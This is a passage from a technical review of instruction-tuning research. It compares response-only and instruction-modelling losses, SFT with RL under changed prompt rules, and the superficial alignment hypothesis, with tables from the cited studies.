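LIMA proposed the best-known version of this idea, the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which format to use when responding to users. Critics, including Lambert, object that scores on many tasks keep improving with far more tuning than the hypothesis seems to allow.

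Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) made the hypothesis measurable in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*. They looked for the shortest program that could bring a given model up to a given score, counting any training examples or extra parameters toward its length. If a short program is enough, most of the necessary information must already be in the model. They answer the critics by making the target score part of the definition, so a model can be easy to bring to a good score but hard to bring to the best one.

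For IFEval, they started from three versions of Olmo 3 7B. With random parameters and no pretraining, the best score they could reach was 26.6%. A score that high suggests that a model can satisfy some of IFEval's constraints by accident. With the pretrained model, they reached 68.5% using a program of about 3 megabytes. With the finished assistant, making the program longer than about 1 kilobyte made little difference. Pretraining had made most of the achievable score possible, and later training shortened the program needed to reach it.

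SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, gives less support to the idea that later training only brings out existing abilities. The pretrained version's best IFEval score was 49.6%, compared with 70.5% for the finished version. The extra 21 points could be new ability, or the search may have missed a better program for the pretrained version. Both finished models had also trained on examples made for IFEval, which Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge could explain part of the effect.

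*Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) reports a narrower experiment that distinguishes having an ability from showing it. It tested whether OLMo 2 models could keep track of where things are in a story. Instruction tuning raised their scores by up to 52.4 points when they had to answer questions. It did not improve their scores on an implicit measure of the same ability, and the 1-billion-parameter model's score on that measure fell from 88.5% to 78.0%.

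### The missing seven points

Response tuning still had a win rate of only about 43%, where 50% would have meant equality. If pretraining supplied everything, there should have been no gap, so training on instruction-response pairs must add something. What it adds can't be identified from the average, because the win rate would be about the same if the response-tuned model were slightly worse on every request, or if it were just as good on 87% of them and lost every comparison on the other 13%.

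An and colleagues provide a better picture. They repeated response tuning on four newer models and tested them on InFoBench, which splits each of 500 instructions into separate requirements. The table gives the percentage of requirements that each model met, after tuning on the Alpaca data:

| Model | Untuned | Responses only | Instruction–response pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36 | 69 | 77 |
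| Gemma-2-9B | 28 | 74 | 79 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 34 | 71 | 75 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 21 | 60 | 68 |

Training on responses alone produces 80–90% of the improvement that comes from training on instruction-response pairs. The rest seems to come largely from following the details of a request. One request was for exam questions on thermodynamics, each followed by bracketed keywords with semicolons between them. The model trained on pairs did this. The model trained on responses alone wrote reasonable questions, but put the keywords first and separated them with commas.

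This gap matters more when a request has several requirements. If a request has four, and a model's chance of meeting each is independent of the others, Llama-3.1-8B would meet all four 35% of the time after training on pairs and 23% of the time after training on responses alone.

Less strict measures can miss the difference. Human raters judged 97% of the response-tuned Llama model's answers acceptable, compared with 99% for the model trained on instruction-response pairs and 5% for the untuned model, but their guidelines allowed acceptable answers to miss minor requirements. AlpacaEval's judge also rates each answer as a whole. The evidence that training barely needs instructions is therefore strongest for general relevance and weakest for following instructions exactly, which is what critics of the next-token loss are most concerned about.

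Response tuning also complicates the mutual-information argument, which describes what the tuning loss rewards. A response-tuned model follows instructions even though its loss never rewarded that, so a tuned model's success is not good evidence that the loss taught it to follow instructions.

### What tuning changes in an answer

Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, examined which words in an answer come from tuning. They had a tuned model write a response, then checked the probability the base model assigned to the same next token at each position. Using Llama 2 models, they compared full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the parameters, with LoRA, which adds a small number of new parameters and trains only those.

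With LoRA, the tuned model differed from the base model mainly in the first 5% of each sentence and in style. After that, the base model would usually have continued the sentence in the same way. Using 52 or even 326 times as much data did not noticeably improve the answers. This fits the idea that tuning gets an answer started in the right way and the model continues it using what it learned in pretraining. But a change that affects few tokens isn't necessarily simple. Hewitt and colleagues point out that a weak chess program might choose the same move as a strong one 95% of the time, and the other 5% could be very hard to learn.

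Full fine-tuning changed words throughout the response, often for the worse. GPT-4 rated answers from a LoRA model trained on 1,000 examples as more factual and useful than those from a fully tuned model trained on 326,000. Ghosh and colleagues also asked human experts to trace incorrect or unhelpful phrases back to the training data. The experts linked 87% of 1,000 phrases from fully tuned models to training examples about similar concepts, compared with 13.9% of 500 phrases from LoRA models.

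In one case, a user asked what causes the northern lights, and the model described good places to see them. The answer was accurate, but the model had taken it from a training example that asked a different question. Critics of the next-token loss fear this kind of failure, in which a model reproduces a reference response on the right topic without answering the question asked.

Ghosh and colleagues blame this on full fine-tuning with the open datasets they used, and they didn't study preference optimisation or RL. Meta's own chat version of Llama 2 7B did better than any of their models, and they attribute this to RL or better data. Full fine-tuning doesn't always prevent a model from using what it learned in pretraining, since Hewitt and colleagues adjusted all the parameters in their response-tuning experiments.

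### Newer models that answer out of habit

More recent tests show that tuned models can still give a familiar kind of answer when the instruction specifies a different one. *The Atomic Instruction Gap* (2025) compared base and tuned models on multiple-choice questions with different styles of option label. Tuning raised average accuracy in nine of ten comparisons but reduced the models' sensitivity to label style in only five. The tuned models also often gave answers outside the set of labels they were told to use. A model can evidently learn the usual form of an answer, as Kung and Peng's T5 quickly did, without learning to adopt whatever form the instruction specifies.

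In *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, Farajidizaji and Raina (2026) tested the tuned versions of Qwen3.5, Alibaba's family of open models. They first asked each model to answer multiple-choice questions normally, then told it to pick a wrong option. On reading questions for middle-school students, the 0.8-billion-parameter model still chose the correct option for 95.7% of the questions it had answered correctly before. Choosing at random would have given 25%. The 27-billion-parameter model chose the correct option for only 4.2%.

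These models had to answer without reasoning first, which may have especially hurt the small ones. Their training also went beyond SFT, so the failures can't be attributed to the next-token loss. But Farajidizaji and Raina note that the models share a training recipe and differ mainly in size, and the smallest and largest behaved in nearly opposite ways. Larger models didn't always do better. When told to give twice the answer to an arithmetic problem, the 27-billion-parameter model gave the undoubled answer more often than the 9-billion one on one of three datasets, even though it was better at solving the problems.

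## What happens when a rule in the prompt changes after training?

The small Qwen3.5 models that kept choosing correct options when the prompt asked for wrong ones had gone through several kinds of training, so it's hard to say which one caused this. A more controlled experiment tunes a model on one task under one stated rule, then changes the rule in the prompt. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai et al., 2025) reports this experiment on Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, an open Meta model that accepts text and images. More SFT made the model worse under the new rule and RL made it better, and the paper's title became a common summary of how the two methods differ. A second team later reproduced the collapse from SFT but prevented most of it by varying the rule in the training data.

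### A card game and a walk through New York

The card game deals four playing cards and asks for an equation that uses each card's value exactly once and equals 24. During training, the prompt states that the jack, queen and king all count as 10. In the test, the prompt changes their values to 11, 12 and 13. For a hand of an ace, a 3, a 6 and a king, (10 × 3) − (6 ÷ 1) is correct under the training rule, while 6 × (13 − 1) ÷ 3 is correct under the new one. The model must list the cards and their values before it gives the equation, which reveals the rule it applied. Every test hand has at least one face card, because a hand without any has the same answers under both rules.

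The navigation task uses routes through New York City. The prompt contains written directions, the landmarks in view and a list of permitted actions. In training, the model turns by naming a compass direction, as in "turn_direction(north)". In the test, the only permitted turns are left, right, slightly left and slightly right. The written directions often include both kinds of word, such as "turn right to face north", so in many cases the model only has to pick out a different word from the same sentence.

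Chu and colleagues began with a round of SFT, then continued from that shared starting point in two ways, using equal amounts of computation. One was more SFT on correct responses. The other was RL, with a reward of 5 for a correct equation and penalties for wrong or illegal ones. Both used only the original rule. Accuracy under the new rule was:

| Task | Starting model (%) | After more SFT (%) | After RL (%) |
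|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Card game, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Card game, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |

The navigation scores are for single steps. If errors were independent, a model that gets 91.8% of steps right would complete a ten-step route about 43% of the time.

The most striking result is in text navigation. The starting model, which had already had some SFT, still handled the new commands on four steps out of five, so further SFT removed an ability the model already had. In one failure Chu and colleagues show, the prompt allows only left and right turns, but the model outputs "turn_direction(northwest)". They report that this kind of error became more frequent as SFT went on.

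The card game is weaker evidence. Even after RL, the model failed on 85% of hands. The new rule requires arithmetic with numbers above 10, which never came up in training, so a model could read the rule correctly and still fail. The sample prompt for the new rule also contradicts itself, giving the values as 11, 12 and 13 in the task description but still counting all three cards as 10 in the output format. If the actual test prompts had the same error, it's unclear what a low score means.

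SFT also did some damage unrelated to the instructions. When Chu and colleagues trained the model on pictures of black cards and tested it on red ones, with the rules unchanged, SFT lowered its accuracy from 23.6% to 13.7%, while RL raised it to 41.2%.

RL needed enough SFT beforehand to establish the output format, but not so much that the model could no longer adapt to a new rule. When Chu and colleagues applied RL directly to the base model, without SFT, every run of the card game failed. The base model wrote long, rambling responses, in one case a Python program for solving the puzzle, and the scoring program couldn't extract an answer to reward. RL also failed when it started from a model with so much SFT that its accuracy under the new navigation rule was below 1%.

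### How the ability fades

The results above compare a few points in training. Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, followed the card game through the whole of SFT and found that accuracy under the new rule rose at first and then fell:

| Model | Early in SFT (%) | After full SFT (%) | After RL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B | 17.52 | 8.97 | 15.38 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 19.67 | 17.09 | 19.66 |

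They conclude that RL mostly restores what later SFT took away. However, the differences are small. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, a follow-up paper by an overlapping team (Jin, Luan and colleagues, 2025), reports that the test set has 234 hands. At that size, the gap between Llama's early peak and its score after RL is five hands, and Qwen's whole decline is six. The early peak is also somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose it by looking at the test scores.

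The follow-up paper started RL on Qwen from 16 points in its SFT. RL improved accuracy under the new rule when it started from the eight middle points and lowered it when it started from the three earliest or five latest. No run beat the best score from SFT alone. How much RL helps in this game thus depends heavily on when SFT stops.

A developer would have had trouble choosing that moment from the loss. In the Llama run, the loss under the training rule kept falling while accuracy under the new rule declined. Even the loss on examples of the new rule was misleading, because for a while it rose as accuracy improved. Jin and colleagues attribute this to the model misreading the face cards more often, which produced large penalties, while getting better at finding an equation when it read them correctly.

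### Scoring answers by the old rule

A model that scores low under a new rule may have become worse at the task, or it may still do the task well but follow the old rule. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test designed to distinguish these cases, using Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

They kept the card game and added Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull a box, so one bad push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. The training data had 3,981 examples, each pairing a position on a 6 × 6 board with the next move in a solution found by a search program. The training prompts always called the moves Up, Down, Left and Right. The test puzzles were no harder than the training ones, but the prompts renamed the moves in one of three ways: as the numbers 1 to 4, as the letters A to D, or as the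 arbitrary set "*", "&", "1" and "M".

Lin and colleagues then built what they call a "fake" environment. Its prompt tells the model to answer with numbers, but its scoring program accepts only the original words. A model that follows the prompt scores zero, and a model that solves the puzzle while ignoring the new names gets full marks. The success rates, from 0 to 1, were:

| Model and training data | Original names | Letters | Numbers | Arbitrary set | Fake environment |
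|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, fixed names | 0.98 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.93 |
| Qwen, varied names | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0 |
| Llama, fixed names | 0.92 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Llama, varied names | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0 |

When the names were fixed during training, both models scored zero on every new set of names. They scored almost as well in the fake environment as on the original task. They could still solve the puzzles, but they answered with the old names regardless of which names the prompt gave. This is close to the instruction-blind model that the mutual-information argument allows. The names were the same in every training prompt, so a model could ignore them without doing worse in training.

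Early in training, most of the models' answers used the commands that the new prompt permitted, but this share then fell quickly. This fits the evidence that pretraining supplies much of a model's ability to follow instructions. Here, SFT on a single fixed prompt overrode that ability.

The card game results were less uniform. Llama solved 71% of hands under the training rule and none when the prompt made every face card worth 5. It scored 0.68 in the fake environment, as in Sokoban. Qwen solved 61% under the training rule and 23% when face cards were worth 5, but only 1% in the fake environment. Simply applying the old rule doesn't explain Qwen's failures in this game. That explanation holds for the other three combinations of model and task.

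### Varying the rule in training

For the rows with varied names in the table, Lin and colleagues changed only the training data and kept the ordinary next-token loss. For each training example, they drew four random words, put them in the prompt as the names of the four moves, and used the matching word as the reference response.

A model that ignored the names could no longer score well in training. Even if it identified the right move and the four permitted words, it couldn't tell which word meant which move, so it could do no better than give each word a probability of 1/4, for a penalty of ln 4, or 1.386 nats, on every example. After this training, both models succeeded on 84–92% of puzzles with names not used in training, and their scores in the fake environment fell to zero. On the original task, Qwen's score dropped slightly, from 0.98 to 0.91, and Llama's drop was negligible.

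In the card game, they varied the values of the face cards in the same way, for example making all three worth 8, or making them worth 7, 8 and 9. When the test prompt then made them all worth 5, Qwen's success rate was 0.71, up from 0.23, and Llama's was 0.64, up from zero.

But this did little for the rule that Chu and colleagues had tested. With face cards worth 11, 12 and 13, Qwen's score went from 0.06 to 0.07 and Llama's from 0 to 0.06. Arithmetic seems to be the main obstacle. When Lin and colleagues kept the rule the same but included a number between 14 and 19 in the hand, models trained on answers alone solved only 2% of hands. Their claim that varied prompts "effectively" resolve the earlier instruction-following failures is too broad, because the models learned to use a new rule but not to calculate with larger numbers.

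Chu and colleagues tested whether their training data were at fault by repeating SFT on card games that included wrong attempts and messages from the checking program. Accuracy under the new rule still fell, so they concluded that memorization comes from "the fundamental nature of SFT training". *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) draws the same conclusion from this result, attributing memorization to the structure of the training objective. However, the added data varied the attempts but not the rule. The face cards still counted as 10 in every example, so a model could ignore the rule and still fit the training data. Lin and colleagues varied the rule in training and got a different result.

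They also tried adding a penalty to the loss for moving the model's parameters away from their original values. In Sokoban, the strongest penalty raised Llama's success with new names from zero to between 0.48 and 0.67, but lowered its success with the original names from 0.92 to 0.77. In the card game, even a weak penalty lowered Llama's success under the training rule from 0.71 to 0.56, while its success when face cards were worth 5 rose only to 0.17. Varied data worked much better for both the original and the changed prompts.

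The penalty results may help explain why RL did less damage than SFT in the original experiment. The RL reward didn't require the model to use the stated rule either, because face cards counted as 10 in every training prompt and a model that memorized this earned the same reward as one that checked the prompt each time. So a reward for following the rule can't explain the difference. Lin and colleagues cite earlier studies that found RL-tuned models stay closer to their base model than SFT-tuned ones. If that happened here, RL may have preserved more of the original ability to follow instructions, as the penalty did.

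### Written-out reasoning

In the experiments so far, the reference responses in Sokoban and the card game gave only an answer. Lin and colleagues also trained on responses that worked through the problem first, a format often called chain of thought. As a comparison, they trained the same models with RL. Qwen's success rates were:

| Training | Sokoban, new names | Sokoban, two boxes | Cards, all face cards worth 5 | Cards, face cards worth 11, 12, 13 |
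|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers, fixed rule | 0 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| Answers, varied rules | 0.84–0.92 | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.07 |
| Reasoning, fixed rule | 0.22–0.80 | 0.57 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Reasoning, varied rules | 0.97–1.00 | 0.58 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| RL | 0.55–0.76 | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Reasoning helped where varied rules had not. Qwen's success rate rose to 0.86 under the rule that counts face cards as 11, 12 and 13, even though every training example counted them as 10. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out that Chu and colleagues trained without long written-out reasoning, which may be one reason their model did so badly.

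This result also limits what we can conclude from the loss. With a fixed rule, a model could ignore the rule without increasing its training loss, whether or not the responses contained reasoning. Yet after training on reasoning, the models usually applied the new rule in the card game. One possible explanation, which Lin and colleagues didn't test, is that the reasoning restates the card values before using them, so the model learns to copy them from the prompt. Training on reasoning was less reliable in Sokoban, where Llama solved 21–43% of puzzles with new names and scored 0.32 in the fake environment. Combining reasoning with varied names raised its success rate to at least 95% and reduced its score in the fake environment to zero.

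SFT with reasoning and varied rules beat RL on almost every test, but the comparison is less favorable to SFT than it looks because the reasoning examples came from a model trained with RL. Lin and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a newer model, on each task with RL, then sampled 16 responses per problem and kept the correct ones. The method also still needed a program to check the answers.

The RL runs may also have been weak. The original models rarely earned any reward, so Lin and colleagues first gave them ten steps of SFT on the reasoning examples. In Sokoban, the reward depended on matching the reference move, although other moves might also lead to a solution. Llama solved only 43% of puzzles with the original names after RL, compared with 99% after SFT on reasoning. A better RL run might have improved results on the new names too. On five-card hands, which are harder than the four-card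 hands used in training, Llama did better after RL (0.37) than after training on reasoning with varied rules (0.23).

### How far variation reaches

The Sokoban experiment is good evidence that SFT on a fixed prompt, using the next-token loss, can produce a model that ignores a rule in its prompt. It is equally good evidence that the loss doesn't force this outcome, because the same loss produced models that followed new rules when the rules varied in the training data.

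The evidence covers two tasks and two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge. For each method, they also reported the checkpoint with the best average across the tests, so a developer who couldn't see those tests should expect somewhat lower scores. Both tasks have answers that a program can check, and it's harder to say what varying the rule would mean for a request such as writing a kind letter. Wider comparisons are broadly consistent with these results. A survey by Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, suggests that poor generalization after SFT may come from unfavorable training conditions. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) matched RL on general reasoning by improving the SFT data, though they didn't test a changed rule.

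The new rules were also similar to the ones varied in training. Training on moves with random names is direct practice for moves named A to D, so the results don't show that the model would cope if the prompt said that the player could now pull boxes, or asked for the worst move instead of the best. To use this remedy, a developer has to guess which parts of the prompt users will change and generate correct responses for each version. This is easy when a program can rename four commands, but much harder for open-ended requests.

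The risk is therefore probably greatest when a developer tunes a model for a single job with one prompt template, as in these experiments. General instruction-tuning data vary much more, but the same problem could arise with any part of the prompt that never changes, such as instructions that a developer puts at the top of every example.

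## Does it help to train on the instruction text as well as the response?

With a different loss, developers might not have to guess which rules to vary in the training data. The smallest change is to train the model to predict the prompt as well as the response. In several experiments, this raised general test scores, mostly where the responses were short. There is much less evidence that it makes models better at following instructions.

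### Two weights

Chatterjee and colleagues give the general form of this loss, which they call weighted instruction tuning. Let $q_1, \dots, q_m$ be the tokens of the prompt, meaning the instruction and any input, and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ those of the response. For one example, the loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\left[\lambda_p\sum_{s=1}^{m}\log p_\theta(q_s \mid q_{<s}) + \lambda_r\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(y_t \mid q, y_{<t})\right]$$

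where $\lambda_p$ is the weight of each prompt token, $\lambda_r$ is the weight of each response token, and $N$ is the number of tokens whose weight isn't zero. Weights of (0, 1) give ordinary instruction tuning. Weights of (1, 1) give instruction modelling, which treats the whole example like a page of pretraining text.

A third option keeps $\lambda_r$ at 1 and sets $\lambda_p$, called the prompt loss weight, to a value between 0 and 1. OpenAI's tuning service used to offer this setting, with a default of 0.01. *Instruction Fine-Tuning* (Huerta-Enochian and Ko, 2024) reports that the company removed it in January 2024 for unknown reasons.

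The effect of a given weight depends heavily on the lengths of the prompt and the response. Suppose that one prompt contains a long complaint and asks for a one-line summary, for 190 prompt tokens and 10 response tokens. Another asks briefly for a letter, for 10 prompt tokens and 190 response tokens. The response's share of the total weight is:

| Weights (prompt, response) | Long prompt, short response | Short prompt, long response |
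|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 100% | 100% |
| (0.01, 1) | 84% | 99.9% |
| (0.2, 1) | 21% | 99% |
| (1, 1) | 5% | 95% |

If training cuts the summary's average penalty from 1.0 to 0.5, the loss falls by 0.5 under ordinary tuning but by only 0.025 under instruction modelling. The choice of weights hardly matters for the letter.

Multiplying both weights by the same number only rescales the loss, so (0, 0.4) is ordinary instruction tuning with a loss 0.4 times as large. At most, this acts like a change in the learning rate. Adam, the usual optimizer, removes most of that effect because it divides each update by the typical size of recent gradients.

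### Short responses and small datasets

Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, tuned Llama-2-7B with both losses on seven datasets, six of them subsets that other researchers had selected from larger collections. They left the tokens of the chat format out of the loss. The table gives the average score on 18 standard tests, such as knowledge and reasoning questions, and the win rate on an early version of AlpacaEval that compares answers with those of an older OpenAI model:

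| Training data | Examples | Tests, ordinary loss | Tests, instruction modelling | Win rate, ordinary loss (%) | Win rate, instruction modelling (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0 | 49.3 | 49.3 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| LIMA | 1,030 | 48.8 | 49.6 | 33.1 | 32.9 |
| Alpagasus Dolly 3k | 2,996 | 46.6 | 49.0 | 13.4 | 15.1 |
| Alpagasus Alpaca 5k | 5,305 | 45.3 | 47.5 | 16.3 | 19.5 |
| Alpagasus Dolly 9k | 9,229 | 45.5 | 48.0 | 21.5 | 30.8 |
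| Less Tydiqa | 13,533 | 48.2 | 48.7 | 5.1 | 10.1 |
| Less MMLU Chat | 13,533 | 47.2 | 47.8 | 4.4 | 9.8 |
| Less BBH ICL | 13,533 | 48.3 | 49.2 | 36.2 | 44.2 |

Instruction modelling scored higher than ordinary tuning on the standard tests with all seven datasets, but mainly because it lowered the model's scores less. Ordinary tuning left the model's average below the base model's on all seven datasets, and instruction modelling left it below on six. The paper's headline gain of over 100% on AlpacaEval comes from Less MMLU Chat, where the win rate was 4.4% with ordinary tuning and 9.8% with instruction modelling. That is still far below the 33% the model reached with either loss when trained on LIMA's thousand examples.

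Shi and colleagues found that instruction modelling helped more when prompts were long relative to responses. The gain was larger on a dataset of scientific literature, whose prompts are about 25 times as long as its responses, than on Tülu V2, whose prompts are about half as long as its responses. Instruction modelling also helped more when there were fewer examples, which they tested by drawing samples of different sizes from Tülu V2 while keeping prompts about ten times as long as responses. But a small dataset isn't enough by itself, since training on LIMA this way didn't improve the win rate. The abstract of the final version of *Instruction Tuning with Loss over Instructions* says the method isn't meant to replace current instruction tuning.

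Huerta-Enochian and Ko tuned two 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models on three versions of the Alpaca data, using ten prompt weights from 0 to 1, and tested them on thirteen benchmarks. The weight had no significant effect when the models were trained on either of the two versions with long responses. When they were trained on the version with short responses, a weight of zero was almost always the worst on seven benchmarks. The other six, all translation tests, showed no clear pattern.

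A curve fitted to all the scores for the short-response data put the best weight at 0.242, which falls between the very different weights that worked best on individual tests. Scores on four tests with multiple-choice or short answers peaked at weights between 0.01 and 0.1, with gains of less than two percentage points. Scores on the two tests that required long answers peaked near 1, with gains of around twenty points.

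The twenty-point gains may depend on how Huerta-Enochian and Ko made the short-response data. They reversed examples with long responses, so that the prompt contained the original response and the model had to predict the original request. With a prompt weight of 1, the model therefore trained on predicting full Alpaca answers, which were now part of the prompt. In the response-tuning experiments, training on answers without their requests was enough to produce a fairly good assistant. Training on the prompts in a dataset of long legal documents with one-word labels would not help in this way. When Huerta-Enochian and Ko repeated the experiment on two other datasets without reversing the examples, the prompt weight had a weaker effect.

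### The 525 models

Chatterjee and colleagues ran the largest comparison. They let each weight take six values from 0 to 1, which gives 35 settings once (0, 0) is left out. With five base models and three datasets, this came to 525 tuned models, one for each combination. They averaged each model's scores on five benchmarks, including IFEval and AlpacaEval, and compared the best setting with the ordinary loss. The relative gains, in percent, were:

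| Base model | Tülu-v2 | Alpaca-Cleaned | LIMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10.49 | 14.81 | 0.45 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.61 | 1.04 | 2.15 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.58 | 0.62 | 1.56 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.57 | 20.25 | 1.30 |
| Llama-3-8B | 15.88 | 13.84 | 11.13 |

The average gain is 6.55%, but nine of the fifteen gains are under 3% and the other six are over 10%. The gain listed for Gemma-2-2B on Alpaca-Cleaned is inconsistent with the paper's own scores of 48.85 and 50.87, which give a gain of 4.1%. If those scores are right, the average gain is 6.76%, and eight gains are under 3%.

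A more serious problem is that Chatterjee and colleagues chose the best weights using the same five benchmarks on which they report the gain. The best of many runs will usually beat a single run even if the settings are equally good. If the weights had no effect and repeated runs varied with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the best of the 34 alternatives would beat the ordinary loss by about 1 point on average, at least as much as seven of the fifteen gains. Selecting the best run could not plausibly explain the largest gain, where Mistral's average rose from 53.2 to 64.0, although a single bad run with the ordinary loss might.

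For Mistral on Tülu-v2, the best setting had a prompt weight of zero and a response weight below 1. This is the ordinary response-only loss multiplied by a constant, so the 1.57% gain can't have come from training on the prompt. A gain of that size can evidently come from chance, or from the constant acting like a change in the learning rate.

Chatterjee and colleagues also gave all 525 models a round of preference optimisation (DPO) and tested them again. The average gain over the ordinary loss was 8.01% when they picked the best weights from the new scores, but only 2.44% when they kept the weights that had been best before DPO. The difference suggests how much the selection matters. The smaller figure is a better guide for a developer who has to choose the weights in advance, although it comes from the same benchmarks.

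IFEval is the only one of the five benchmarks designed to test whether models obey precise constraints. The best weights for it averaged 0.48 for prompt tokens and 0.43 for response tokens. Chatterjee and colleagues take the low response weight as a sign that following instructions and conversing fluently call for different settings, but these averages provide little evidence for any particular setting. Picking one of the 35 settings at random would give an average of 0.51 for each weight, and with only fifteen cases, chance alone would typically move the averages by about 0.09.

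The results for individual benchmarks also give some support to ignoring the prompt. A prompt weight of zero was best in 32 of the 75 combinations of model, dataset and benchmark. Only 5 of the 35 settings have that weight, so picking a setting at random for each combination would have selected it about 11 times.

The studies also disagree about response length. Shi and colleagues found that prompt loss helps when responses are short, as did Huerta-Enochian and Ko, while Chatterjee and colleagues report that the best prompt weight was higher on datasets with relatively long responses. But their rank correlation of 0.5 rests on only three datasets, and 0.5 is the smallest positive value possible with three untied points, so it does little to challenge the earlier finding.

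### Why would predicting an instruction help a model obey it?

In theory, it needn't help at all. The probability of a whole example splits into two factors:

$$p(I, x, y) = p(I, x)\; p(y \mid I, x)$$

Instruction modelling also penalizes errors in the first factor, which doesn't involve the response. If every film review comes with the same request, a model can memorize the request and predict it almost perfectly without using it to choose the label, and neither loss would penalize this. With unlimited data and a large enough model, the best response predictions would also be the same under both losses.

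Any benefit must therefore come from how training works in practice. Chatterjee and colleagues suggest that ordinary tuning harms a model's comprehension of prompts. In most of the models they examined, it barely changed the average probability of the reference responses but lowered that of the prompts. Training with the best weights usually reversed this drop. But a model can use a request well without being able to predict it. After tuning, an assistant never has to write the user's side of a conversation, so a lower probability for that text may be harmless.

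Overfitting is a better-supported explanation. A model can soon memorize short responses, and further training teaches it little of general use. Training on the prompt as well gives the model more varied text to predict and makes it harder to fit the responses exactly. Shi and colleagues measured the loss on responses alone after training on LIMA. On the training examples, instruction modelling gave a higher loss than ordinary tuning (1.45 against 1.37), but on examples from another dataset it gave a lower one (1.17 against 1.32). On all seven datasets, models trained with instruction modelling also gave answers to training prompts that overlapped less with the reference responses, although most of the differences were small.

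NEFTune, another way to reduce overfitting, gave similar results without computing a loss on the prompt. It adds random noise to the numerical representations of the tokens during training. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, NEFTune and instruction modelling each raised the AlpacaEval win rate on every dataset except LIMA, six of the seven. Instruction modelling did more to preserve scores on the standard tests. Combining the two raised the win rate further on six datasets, so they may work somewhat differently.

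Both teams argue that common remedies for overfitting can't replace prompt loss, but their evidence is weak. Shi and colleagues penalized the model for moving its predictions away from the base model's. This protected the standard test scores but cut the win rate on a newer version of AlpacaEval from 2.58% to 0.06%, almost as low as the base model's 0.01%. The penalty may have been too strong for the model to learn much. Huerta-Enochian and Ko compared prompt loss with four other methods, including dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Prompt loss did clearly better on a score that rescales each benchmark's results to run from 0 to 1. But on a plain average, the LLaMA 2 model scored 0.537 with prompt loss and 0.541 with dropout.

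But overfitting doesn't explain every gain. Llama-3-8B gained 15.88% on Tülu-v2 after a single pass over 150,000 examples, when it had little opportunity to memorize them. Training on the instructions may have improved comprehension, the run with the ordinary loss may have been a poor one, or the cause may be something else that the experiment didn't isolate.

### Training on prompts alone

Setting the response weight to zero removes the responses from the loss. When Chatterjee and colleagues did this with Tülu-v2, their largest and most varied dataset, the trained model still outperformed the base model on every benchmark except AlpacaEval. With Alpaca-Cleaned and LIMA, the improvement was mostly limited to IFEval. They suggest that developers could train on large collections of requests without paying anyone to write responses.

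This loss never rewards a good answer, so the improvement probably depends on abilities from pretraining, as in response tuning. The IFEval gains also need careful interpretation, because a change in output length or style could satisfy more of IFEval's constraints by accident. The lack of improvement on AlpacaEval suggests that the models hadn't become good general assistants.

Chatterjee and colleagues also tested how sensitive models were to misspellings, rewordings and format changes that kept a request's meaning. Lower response weights consistently made the models less sensitive. This helps users who make typing errors, but it isn't evidence that the models follow instructions, because a model whose output didn't depend on the instruction would also be unaffected by these changes. A better test would also change the request's meaning and check that the answer changes to match. None of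 the three teams trained a model under one rule and then tested it under another, as in the card game and Sokoban experiments.

### Practice in 2026

Many developers still train on responses alone. *Motif 3* (2026) and *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), which document recent models, both describe a loss computed only on the assistant's tokens. The textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual reasons: loss on the prompt "wastes gradient signal" and may lead the model to memorize prompts. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, which covers a widely used training library, describes loss on assistant messages alone as an optional setting.

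Some direct evidence also supports leaving the prompt out of the loss. *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025) reports that the developers of SmolLM3 found small but consistent gains from counting only assistant tokens, particularly on IFEval. This fits the findings about length. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* describes an early mixture of tuning data for the model in which responses averaged about 2,150 tokens and the text before them averaged 266. With responses that long, there would have been little overfitting to short responses for prompt loss to correct.

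Two projects from 2026 trained on the prompt as well as the response. *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model that learns to fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a text instead of always predicting the next one. During tuning, its developers hid tokens in both prompts and responses, but they also changed how they joined and padded the examples, so the model's overall performance doesn't show what effect training on the prompt had.

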